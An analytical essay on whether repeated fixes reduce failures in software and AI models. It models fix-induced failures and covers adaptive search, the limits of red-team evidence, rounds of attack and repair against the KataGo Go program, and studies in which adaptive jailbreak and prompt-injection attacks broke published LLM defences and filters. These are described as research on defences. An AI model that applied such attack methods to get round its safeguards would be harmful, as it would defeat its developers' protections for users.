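Training also has an advantage that most software repairs lack. A model that learns not to give in to pressure about capital cities may also stop giving in about chemistry or history, even though nobody had found those failures. Let G be the average number of other failures that a fix removes in addition to its target. Each fix then removes 1 + G failures and introduces R, so the total falls if

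R < 1 + G.

With an R of 3 and a G of 9, each fix introduces three failures and removes ten, so the number of failures falls by seven. Under the simple branching model, this process would still be far above the threshold.

The flip ratio already takes G into account. If the tasks in a test fairly represent all the model's failures, the ratio estimates R/(1 + G). If we count in tasks and ignore chance, the better edit in *Trace2Skill* had an R of 21 and a G of 56. With twice as many tasks in the test, both numbers would double, but the ratio would still be 0.37.

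G can't stay large indefinitely, because a fix can only remove failures that exist. Suppose each fix removes a fixed share h of all failures. If the model has N failures, then 1 + G = hN, so the total falls only while N is greater than R/h. If h is 1 percent and R is 3, a model with 1,000 failures loses ten and gains three with the first fix. The total then falls more slowly with each fix and settles at about 300. A large G can therefore stop failures from multiplying without eliminating them. Once few failures remain, a fix removes little besides its target, and the condition for further progress is again close to R < 1.

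There is some evidence that G can be large. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the highest-scoring method in Chen and colleagues' study also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced most kinds of misbehaviour in open-ended conversations, where another AI model invented new situations. These net results show that fixes removed more failures than they introduced among behaviours similar to the target. They do not give G and R separately, and they provide little evidence about unrelated behaviours.

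The breadth of a fix depended on how the agents selected it. When three teams worked on jailbreaks with only one test each, their best methods raised the scores on those tests but had almost no average effect on three others. On the unseen tests, new failures cancelled out any extra repairs. G therefore depends on how a team develops its fixes as well as on training itself.

Retraining on all known failures together may also work better than adding fixes one at a time. A later fix can undo an earlier one if nothing in its training data preserves the earlier correction. Joint training keeps all the corrections in the data, and a single run can remove a much larger share of the failures. If each run removed half of them and introduced 30, the total would settle at about 60. A team that started with fewer than 60 failures would therefore usually have more after retraining this way.

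In Chen and colleagues' joint runs, the best submissions reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could not accept any fix that significantly worsened one of the ten. About 2,400 training examples brought the safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. These results show that one training run can reduce many failures together, but the researchers didn't compare joint training with a series of separate fixes.

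Ni and colleagues compared two ways of revising an agent's written instructions: merging all the patches at once and editing after every attempt. The larger agent passed 66 percent of the spreadsheet tasks with merged patches and 62 percent with one-at-a-time edits. That gap is within the usual variation between runs, and the smaller agent did better with one-at-a-time edits on two of three spreadsheet measures. The largest difference was on competition mathematics, where the smaller agent scored 83 percent without instructions, 88 percent with merged patches, and 68 percent after a series of edits, each based on four attempts.

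### Whether R has a defensible value

None of these results supports an estimate of R for AI training. The version updates mix fixes with new abilities, *Trace2Skill* did not change weights, and Chen and colleagues reported changes in average scores, not which tasks each fix broke. Even a perfect measurement of flips would give only R/(1 + G) for one test, and a ratio of 0.4 could mean that R is 0.4 (if G is 0) or 40 (if G is 99).

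A better experiment would start with a known failure and train several fixes for it from different random seeds. The experimenters would rerun the original model to measure how many results flip by chance, use tests that were not used to develop the fixes, and group the newly failed tasks by apparent cause. They would then fix those new failures and repeat the count. This would estimate R for that model, training method and way of grouping failures. At present, researchers can defend only a flip ratio for a particular fix on a particular test, reported alongside the number of chance flips.

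## How adaptive search changes the model

A flip ratio depends on which tasks a test contains, and people rarely choose those tasks at random. A tester who has just seen a model give in to pressure about capital cities will probably try chemistry next. In an *adaptive search* like this, earlier finds and fixes determine where people look next, so a failure's detectability changes during the search. The branching model instead gives every failure a fixed detectability.

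### Looking near recent fixes

Suppose each fix introduces 0.4 failures on average, half of them in the code around the fix and half elsewhere. A team that finds 30 percent of both kinds has an observed ratio of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. It then starts to examine the code around every fix, and finds 90 percent of the new failures there. The observed ratio doubles to

0.4 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.24,

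although the fixes are no worse than before. It has only moved closer to R. Searching near fixes can't close the gap completely, because even a perfect search there would give 0.26.

A manager who saw the ratio double might conclude that the programmers had become careless. If the process is supercritical, better search can also keep the list of known failures from emptying, as in the earlier example with R = 1.5.

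Attackers already search near fixes. Google's Project Zero security research team tracks *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Stone (2022) found that at least half of the zero-days seen in the first six months of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For the whole year, over 40 percent of the 41 zero-days were variants, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*.

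AI models can do the same. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 looked at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had dealt with. One was in GhostScript, which processes documents for printing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), manual analysis and *fuzzing*, which feeds a program random or invalid data, had found nothing. The model then searched the record of past changes, found the flaw, and checked whether a similar one existed elsewhere in the code.

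Most variants don't count towards R, however, because the fix didn't introduce them. A flaw that resembles a patched one is usually a part of the original flaw that the fix missed, or an older instance of the same mistake elsewhere.

### Old failures that look like new ones

After 100 fixes, a team with a new search tool finds 110 failures, for an apparent ratio of 1.1, just above the threshold. The team then runs each failing input on the version just before the suspected fix. The old version works on 30 of the inputs and fails in the same way on the other 80, so the observed ratio is 0.3. Those 80 failures were already in the program, and they join the list of known failures from outside the chain of fixes, as fresh failures do.

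The team removed 100 failures from the list and added 110, so the list is now ten longer. But if the team finds three-quarters of the failures its fixes introduce, R is 0.4. The 100 fixes then removed 100 failures from the program and introduced 40, so the program has 60 fewer than before, even though the list of known failures grew. The list can also empty while the program gets worse.

A team that can't run old versions can also look at how the number of finds per fix changes over time. If the search stays the same, that number gradually falls from 1.1 towards 0.3 as the old failures run out. If fixes had caused all 110 failures, it would stay at 1.1. This comparison doesn't help if the search keeps improving.

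Search has improved a great deal recently. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 found severe vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in projects that fuzzers had already tested for years with millions of hours of computing time. Dividing the number of such finds by the number of recent fixes would greatly overestimate how many failures each fix causes.

The result also depends on which old version is tested. In another post, Stone (2022) traced a flaw in the Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers were exploiting in 2022. An attack on this flaw would succeed against a version from 2012 but fail against one from 2014, so a tester who checked only the 2012 version would wrongly conclude that the flaw had been there all along. The reintroduced flaw counts towards R only if the 2016 change was a fix.

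### Discarding faulty fixes before release

A team can also search each fix for failures before releasing it. If the team repairs the failures it finds, each repair is another fix that may introduce failures of its own, so R doesn't change. If the team discards the fix and tries again, the failures in the discarded attempt need no repair.

Let a candidate fix carry a Poisson number of failures with mean R, and let the pre-release filter catch each one independently with probability f. By the thinning rule used earlier for detectability, the number caught is Poisson with mean Rf, the number missed is Poisson with mean R(1 − f), and the two are independent. A candidate passes if the filter catches nothing, which has probability e^(−Rf). Therefore

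average failures in a released fix = R(1 − f)

average attempts per released fix = e^(Rf).

At R = 1.4 and f = 0.5, a released fix introduces 0.7 failures on average and takes about two attempts (e^0.7). The filter therefore makes a supercritical process subcritical. If the team later finds every failure it released, a chain that starts from one failure takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 released fixes and 6.7 attempts.

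Convergence requires R(1 − f) < 1, so f must exceed 1 − 1/R. At that value, the average number of attempts is e^(R − 1), which is 1.5 at R = 1.4 but 55 at R = 5 and about 8,100 at R = 10. Discarding candidates can therefore make a process converge if it is slightly above the threshold, but takes too many attempts to be practical if it is far above.

The filter is more effective when failures are spread unevenly across candidates. If 28 percent of candidates carry five failures each and the rest carry none, R is still 1.4, but a candidate with five failures has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing at f = 0.5. On average, a released fix then carries 0.06 failures and takes 1.4 attempts.

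Anthropic expects defenders to eventually use models such as Claude Mythos Preview to fix bugs before new code ships, which would raise f. It also warned that attackers may gain more at first.

### What fixed tests leave behind

The formula for a released fix assumes that all failures are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that a candidate carries an average of 0.7 visible failures, which the tests catch 90 percent of the time, and 0.7 hidden ones, which they catch 10 percent of the time. R is still 1.4 and the average f is still 0.5.

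| Kind of failure | In a candidate | In a released fix |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Hidden | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Total | 1.40 | 0.70 |

A released fix again carries 0.7 failures and takes about two attempts, but 90 percent of its failures are now hidden. More tests of the same kind would find only 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.1, or about 0.13 failures per released fix. A team that still believed its tests caught half of all failures would double that to 0.25, about a third of the true 0.7.

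Fixed tests can even favour the worse of two repair methods. One method leaves an average of 0.5 visible and 0.2 hidden failures, and another leaves an average of 1.4 hidden failures and no visible ones. The first passes the tests 63 percent of the time and the second 87 percent. If the team tries both equally often, most of its released fixes come from the second method, and those carry 1.26 failures on average, which is above the threshold.

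*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) presents the same problem as a general law: debugging removes the smallest number of bugs that allows a program to pass its tests. This is almost true by definition, because the programmers in the model fix every bug that makes a test fail and change nothing else. But it explains why, in the three researchers' own experience, a debugging team quickly reaches the point where it finds very little, and then another tester takes over and soon finds several important bugs.

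In the example, a second tester with the opposite strengths, who catches 90 percent of hidden failures and 10 percent of visible ones, would reduce the failures in a released fix from 0.7 to 0.13. Repeating the original test would reduce them only to 0.57. The second tester would also reject more candidates than a repeat of the original test, so a released fix would take 3.6 attempts instead of 2.3.

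### The cost of the next find

An attacker needs only one failure that works, so the number remaining matters less than the effort it takes to find the next one. If failure i turns up at a rate of Eᵢ per hour of search, and the searches for different failures don't interfere, the average time to the next find is

1/(E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + …).

A program might have ten easy failures, which take an average of 100 hours each to find, and 90 hard ones, which take 10,000 hours each. The rates add up to 0.109 per hour, so an attacker finds a failure after about nine hours on average. The team then fixes the ten easy failures, and each fix introduces one hard failure, so R = 1. The program still has 100 failures, but the attacker now needs an average of 100 hours to find the next one, about eleven times as long as before.

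A single careless fix can undo this. If it leaves a variant that takes only ten hours to find, the attacker's average falls back to about nine hours. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) criticizes incomplete patches for letting attackers use zero-days with less effort. A quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, expects attackers to choose the approach that takes the least effort.

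Publishing a fix can reduce the searching attackers have to do, because it shows them where to look. Beer wrote about flaws in a driver for Mali graphics chips that the chips' designer had already corrected, while Android phones from several manufacturers were still waiting for the update. An attacker who read the correction would have had little searching left to do on those phones.

Defenders can search too, but they have to find failures first far more often than attackers do. If a defender finds each failure nine times as fast as an attacker does, the defender finds any particular one first 90 percent of the time. With 100 failures, the attacker still finds about ten of them first, and the chance that the defender finds all 100 first is less than 1 in 30,000.

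### What a clean run of tests can show

A search that finds no failures can still put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. A system with failure rate p passes n independent random trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n clean trials give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. A clean run on 520 prompts bounds the rate at 0.57 percent, or one in 174. It is weak evidence against rarer failures, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520.

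Doctors use the same rule for side effects that were not observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them, because a trial will record no cases of a side effect that nobody would notice, however long it runs.

The bound requires trials that are independent, equally likely to fail, and drawn from the situations of interest. Adaptive search breaks all three conditions.

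Each probe in an adaptive search depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, has run one trial and not a hundred. To get a second trial, somebody has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. (Even fixed tests may contain fewer trials than they seem to. With 25 variations on each template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a set of prompts carries only about 29 percent of the information of the same number of independent ones.)

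The chance of failure also changes during the search. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it. For example, a failure might be in code that each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching. Once an input reaches that code, one in ten later inputs causes the failure. After 300 inputs without a failure, the rule would put the failure rate below 1 percent. But there is a 74 percent chance that none of the 300 inputs would have reached the code, and when one does, the rate will jump to 10 percent.

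*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk of an adaptive search, an effect it calls *adaptive bias*. It also found that reaching the intended level of safety might take orders of magnitude more testing. According to *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like the discovery of new species, the bias shrinks as new finds become rarer. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this on programs whose reachable code is known exactly, because the bias might also level off or grow again.

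Finally, adaptive search samples different situations from those that users meet. In *CART* (2026), adaptive attacks produced more failures than a replay of the original benchmark prompts in every AI model tested, but neither figure is the rate that ordinary users would experience. Similarly, a run with no failures, however many inputs it contains, puts no limit on failures in situations that the search never entered.

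Repeated testing between fixes weakens the bound too. A system that fails 1 percent of the time passes 300 random trials in a row about 5 percent of the time. If a team makes ten useless fixes and runs 300 new trials after each, it has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one set with no failures, and may well stop testing when it does.

A simple remedy is to set aside some random trials from ordinary use and run them once, after the search and the fixing are over. Another is to record how likely the search was to choose each input and correct for that probability. If a tester made some kind of input ten times as common as it is in use, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that ecologists use a similar correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for adaptive surveys of plants and animals, and calls for equivalents in software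 testing.

Researchers have begun to build such methods for language models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had a model begin many answers, then shifted sampling towards those that seemed to be heading for a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which another kind of weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate the probability of harmful outputs that occur about once in 10,000 answers. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers confidence bounds that remain valid when earlier answers determine the next question. All of these methods require known sampling probabilities, which a human attacker following a hunch can't provide.

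A clean adaptive search, one that finds no failure, can still count as evidence if we know how often the search succeeds. Kaur suggests trying it first on a model known to have the failure. If the search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model. If unsafe models failed once in 1,000 random prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence. But if the search also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable one. Published success rates usually leave out the rate against acceptable models.

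### Whether the supply of failures runs out

If a system had a fixed supply of failures and fixes added few new ones, a long enough search would exhaust the supply. Discoveries do become rarer over time, but so slowly that the search may never seem close to finished.

A single bug that causes a failure in a share E of random tests survives t tests with probability of about e^(−Et), which soon becomes negligible. One might expect the failure rate of a whole program to fall equally fast. Yet Adams's records of IBM operating systems showed it falling only as k/t, where k is a constant. Brady and colleagues explained the difference by the huge range of E among the bugs in a large program. Tests remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain are ever harder to trigger. Adding up bugs that are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of E gives a failure rate of k/t, and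 the number of bugs left after t tests is about

N₀ − k log t,

where N₀ is the number at the start and the logarithm is the natural one.

Doubling the number of tests therefore always finds about 0.69k more bugs. With k = 100, a team finds 69 bugs between its 1,000th and 2,000th test, but needs another 2,000 tests for the next 69 and 4,000 for the 69 after that. After 10,000 tests, one test in 100 still fails. The approximation holds only while the number of tests is much larger than the initial number of bugs and much smaller than the number of possible inputs, but most large programs stay in that range for as long as they are in use.

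Fixes that introduce failures fit easily into this model. Brady and colleagues mention a version in which each bug found lowers the total by only 0.85, which corresponds to an R of 0.15 if every fix removes its target. They thought automated tests repeated after each change would quickly remove new bugs in the areas already tested. New bugs elsewhere would remain.

The derivation also assumes that the method of testing never changes. A searcher with new methods in effect restarts testing time from zero, as happens when a second tester takes over. The decades-old bugs that Opus 4.6 found in heavily fuzzed programs fit this account. A falling number of finds may therefore mean only that one search method is nearly exhausted.

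In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that for language models, the answer depends on where people use them. Across all possible tasks, tools and users, new kinds of failure may keep appearing forever, and then no finite list of fixes can cover every kind. Such a list might still cover nearly all the failures that occur, if the missing kinds are rare enough. But most systems work in what the paper calls a patch, which here means a limited setting, not a software fix. An example is reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, with the same documents, tools, users and standards throughout. The paper argues that failures within a patch belong to a limited catalogue of recurring kinds.

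Their evidence is that published surveys of language-model errors sort between about 10,000 and 300,000 failures into only 8 to 20 categories. They infer from this that the number of known categories grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At the rate they assume, finding five more categories takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

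Those multiples depend heavily on the assumed curve, and nobody has measured how the number of categories grows within a single patch. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the growth might follow a power law instead. If the number of categories grew as the square root of the number of failures, going from 17 categories to 22 would take only 1.7 times as many failures.

The finite catalogue is also an assumption. Arbuzov and colleagues adopt it because model behaviour varies so much between settings, and they do not claim to have proved it. Their categories are much broader than failures in the sense of this model. The category "wrong arithmetic" could contain any number of separate failures, and a fix could add another without adding a category.

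Even a truly finite catalogue would describe a patch only until something important about the patch changed. A fix that gives the system a new tool or document source can change which failures are possible. Attackers can too, because they have no reason to send the kind of contract the system was built to review.

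## Repeated rounds of attack and repair

One can test whether fixing converges against adaptive attackers by attacking a system, repairing it and attacking it again. If the process is converging, later attacks should succeed less often or take more effort. A new successful attack does not show that the repair introduced the weakness, because it may have been there before.

### Go programs

The longest records of this kind come from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people do. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported training an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97 percent of games, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It lures KataGo into surrounding one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a trap that people easily learn to avoid.

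KataGo's developer began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table lists their results after those of Wang and colleagues. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. A GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day.

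| KataGo version | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Additional training for the attacker, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before repairs | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 |

Each attacker after the first was trained from an earlier one, so each needed less additional training than the last. Training each from scratch would have taken 2,223, 3,378, 4,476 and 3,671 GPU-days, so the repairs may have increased the training needed by someone without an earlier attacker to start from. These totals were still only 9 to 13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

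The repairs worked against known attacks. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the third attack to KataGo's training, and by May that attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. The fourth attack exploited a weakness older than this repair. It also beat the December 2023 version in 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 percent for the third attack.

It can be hard to tell when a weakness arose, because an attack may fail on an older version that already has it. Another attack tricked KataGo's December 2023 version into giving away two stones at a bad moment, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. It did much worse against other versions, but KataGo's developer found that older versions misjudged the same positions. The attacker had probably just learned how to steer one particular version into them.

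Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of their own. In each round they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired version, raising KataGo's search level as the attacker improved.

| Round | Repair, GPU-days | Next attack, GPU-days | Highest search level in attack training, visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
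| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The process seemed to be converging through the eighth round. The second attacker reached 1,024 visits in 439 GPU-days, while the fifth used about twice as many GPU-days and reached only 32 visits. But the researchers kept some of the later runs short to save compute, and the ninth attacker, with a longer run, reached 512. It won 59 percent of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. It also beat every earlier repaired version at high search levels, so the earlier attackers had missed an existing weakness, and stopping after round eight would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

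The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attacks. With a moderate amount of search, each repaired version usually beat all the earlier attackers too, probably because its training data still included games from every round. But ordinary play seems to have become weaker. The final version lost 66 percent of its games against the unrepaired KataGo it started from, with both at 4,096 visits. If the repairs caused this, the damage is fix-induced, but a win rate can't be converted into a number of failures.

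There is also some evidence that the repairs helped. At 4,096 visits, the original attack had won 97 percent of games against the unrepaired program, while two attackers that had not trained on the intermediate versions won only 4 and 5 percent against the final version. At 512 visits, those two attackers still won 81 and 91 percent.

How the model applies depends on what counts as one failure. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, location and contents, though these differences matter little to a human player. Each of the nine repairs either removed one of many failures, if each variety of ring counts separately, or incompletely fixed the same failure, if all rings count as one. In both cases, the attacks would continue even if R were zero.

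Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, a different design from KataGo's, and a ring attack beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

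*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. A repair reduced the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point. Running the new attacker on the unrepaired network would help show whether that weak point existed before the repair. The repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96 to 94.5 percent.

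### Defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Most defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although the original tests had reported failure rates near zero for most of them.

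Two defences that add to or mark up the prompt stopped about 99 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. The most resistant of four detectors that screen text for attacks still failed 71 percent of the time. In a competition to break the defences, more than 500 people collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69 percent.

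Many of these failures probably predated the defences. For prompt-based defences, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without the defence. These defences had blocked the attacks in the fixed tests but not similar ones.

The study has only one round, since nobody repaired the defences and attacked them again. It also doesn't show how much harder the defences made an attack, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately asked only whether each defence could be broken. A defence could still count as broken even if it made attacks take a hundred times as much effort.

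They noted that in image recognition, training had given meaningful protection only when the attacks adapted during training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applied a similar idea to language models by training an attacker and a defender against each other. The success rate of one established attack fell from 45.0 to 7.2 percent, and another's fell from 61.6 to 25.3 percent. The jointly trained attacker succeeded 11.3 percent of the time. But the established attacks were general-purpose methods, which Nasr and colleagues consider too weak a test unless someone adapts them to the defence. As in Go, a new attacker trained against the finished defender would be a harder test.

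Another approach is to accept that some attacks will succeed and to repair the system quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested filters that learn from a few examples of each new jailbreak. The best method greatly reduced the success of both similar and unfamiliar attacks, while refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. One repair therefore removed many failures (G was above zero) but probably introduced some too. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so it can't show how attackers would respond to the repairs.

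Developers have also repaired the filters themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules. Developers can change the rules and retrain the filters when new threats appear. One weakness of these filters was that they examined answers in isolation. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a filter that reads each answer together with the conversation. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

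If testers found successful attacks at a constant rate, 1,700 hours without one would give 95 percent confidence that finding one takes more than about 570 hours on average. But the rate may rise as attackers learn, and an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would not count as a success. To show that the new filter made successful attacks take longer to find, one would need to give comparable testers the same task on both generations. The new system also refused 0.05 percent of exchanges in real traffic, and some of those refusals may have been needless.

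Attack success rates can rise again after falling. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran the same two types of automated attack on three Anthropic models. Each type tried 7,826 harmful requests, and a success counted only if at least four of five AI judges confirmed it.

| Model | Successes in 15,652 attempts | Success rate | Attempts per success |
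|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 902 | 5.76% | 17 |
| Fable 5 | 426 | 2.72% | 37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,282 | 8.19% | 12 |

If each successful attack counts as a failed task, these totals bound the flip ratio. The ratio is at most 426/902, or 0.47, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and at least 1,282/426, or 3.0, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the rise. Running that attacker against Fable 5 would help separate the effect of the new attacker from that of the new model. The new models were also general updates rather than repairs, so any weaknesses they introduced would mostly count as fresh failures. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request, worked in less than 0.2 percent of about 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models, so a team that tested only those disguises would have thought its work was nearly finished.

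### Variants of patched vulnerabilities

Attackers of ordinary software also return after repairs. Project Zero found that vendors often blocked only the path a sample attack had used and left other paths to the same flaw open. Stone listed related flaws in one part of the Chromium browser that were catalogued in 2016, 2021 and 2022, and the fix for the 2022 flaw was incomplete.

The share of zero-days related to known flaws rose from 25 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2022. There were only 24 zero-days in 2020 and 41 in 2022, so a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The two reviews also may not have used the same definition. According to Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*, more than a fifth of the zero-days in 2022 were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021.

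Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024. Their review does not report what share were variants. The total is also a poor guide to how difficult an attack is. Some attacks on phones in 2025 combined three or more flaws for a single goal, so better defences can increase the number of zero-days that attackers use.

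Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the 2025 zero-days, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues took this as a sign that stronger browser defences were working, though attackers had also become better at hiding. Business software and equipment accounted for a record 48 percent. Repairs may have made browsers harder to attack and sent attackers to easier targets. Some attacks remained simple. A single flaw in an image-reading library on Samsung phones was enough to give attackers access to all of a user's photos and videos.

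### When AI systems find the vulnerabilities

Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up both attack and defence in 2026. The earlier figures for the Linux kernel imply about 1,000 more vulnerability fixes per version, though they do not show how many of those vulnerabilities were found by AI. If these extra fixes are as risky as the stable patches, they would introduce 60 to 280 failures. The kernel would still improve, but developers would see more regressions even though no individual fix was riskier. Linaro's regression count is for 2025, which is too early to test this.

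Acting on false reports lowers the threshold for R. Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which 300 are real, and maintainers change the code in response to every report. At R = 0.2, they remove 300 failures and introduce 200. If only 100 reports were real, they would remove 100 failures and still introduce 200, so the program would end up with 100 more than before. The threshold in this case is the share of reports that are real. Maintainers can bring it back to one by confirming each failure before they change the code.

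Faster discovery can also overwhelm a team that confirms every report. The team in the earlier example made 20 fixes a week, so it could keep up with 10 fresh failures a week if R was below 0.5. If AI search raised fresh failures to 18 a week, R would have to be below 0.1.

### Whether attacks became more expensive

The largest falls in attack success come from experiments with a single repair, such as the joint training of attacker and defender. The three longer records are less encouraging, because none shows attacks taking more effort in every round. The extra training needed to beat KataGo fell from one public version to the next. In the nine-round experiment, attacks seemed to get harder until the last attacker succeeded. Against Anthropic's models, the number of attempts per success rose and then fell.

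Tests run immediately after a repair tend to give good results because they often use the attack that the repair was designed to stop. Results may also depend on who runs the test, since developers have a reason to publish defences that seem to work and outside researchers have a reason to publish attacks that break them. There is evidence that repairs can quickly make a known attack much less effective, but weaker evidence that they make the next attack harder.

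None of these studies measures R directly. They record how often attacks succeed, but R also includes failures unrelated to the attack, such as needless refusals or weaker play.

| Source | What it measured | What an estimate of R would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | Win rates and training costs | The number of separate new weaknesses after each repair, checked against the version before it |
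| Nasr and colleagues | Success rates against finished defences | The same tests on each model without its defence, and a count of new failures on harmless tasks |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | Attack success before and after training | The requests that failed only after training, grouped by cause |
| *Rapid Response* | Attack success and refusals after a repair | New needless refusals and new openings for attack, grouped by cause |
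| Perez and Sharma | Attacks and refusals on a new system | The failures that each change to the filters introduced |
| Franco | Success rates against three models | The same attacker throughout, and a record of which training changes were fixes |
| Google | Variants among exploited flaws | The number of patches, and whether a patch introduced each variant |

Some of this work is still possible for KataGo because many of its past versions can still be downloaded. Researchers could test the positions from each successful attack on the versions before and after every repair. As with the gift of two stones, they would need to examine the positions themselves as well as the win rates.
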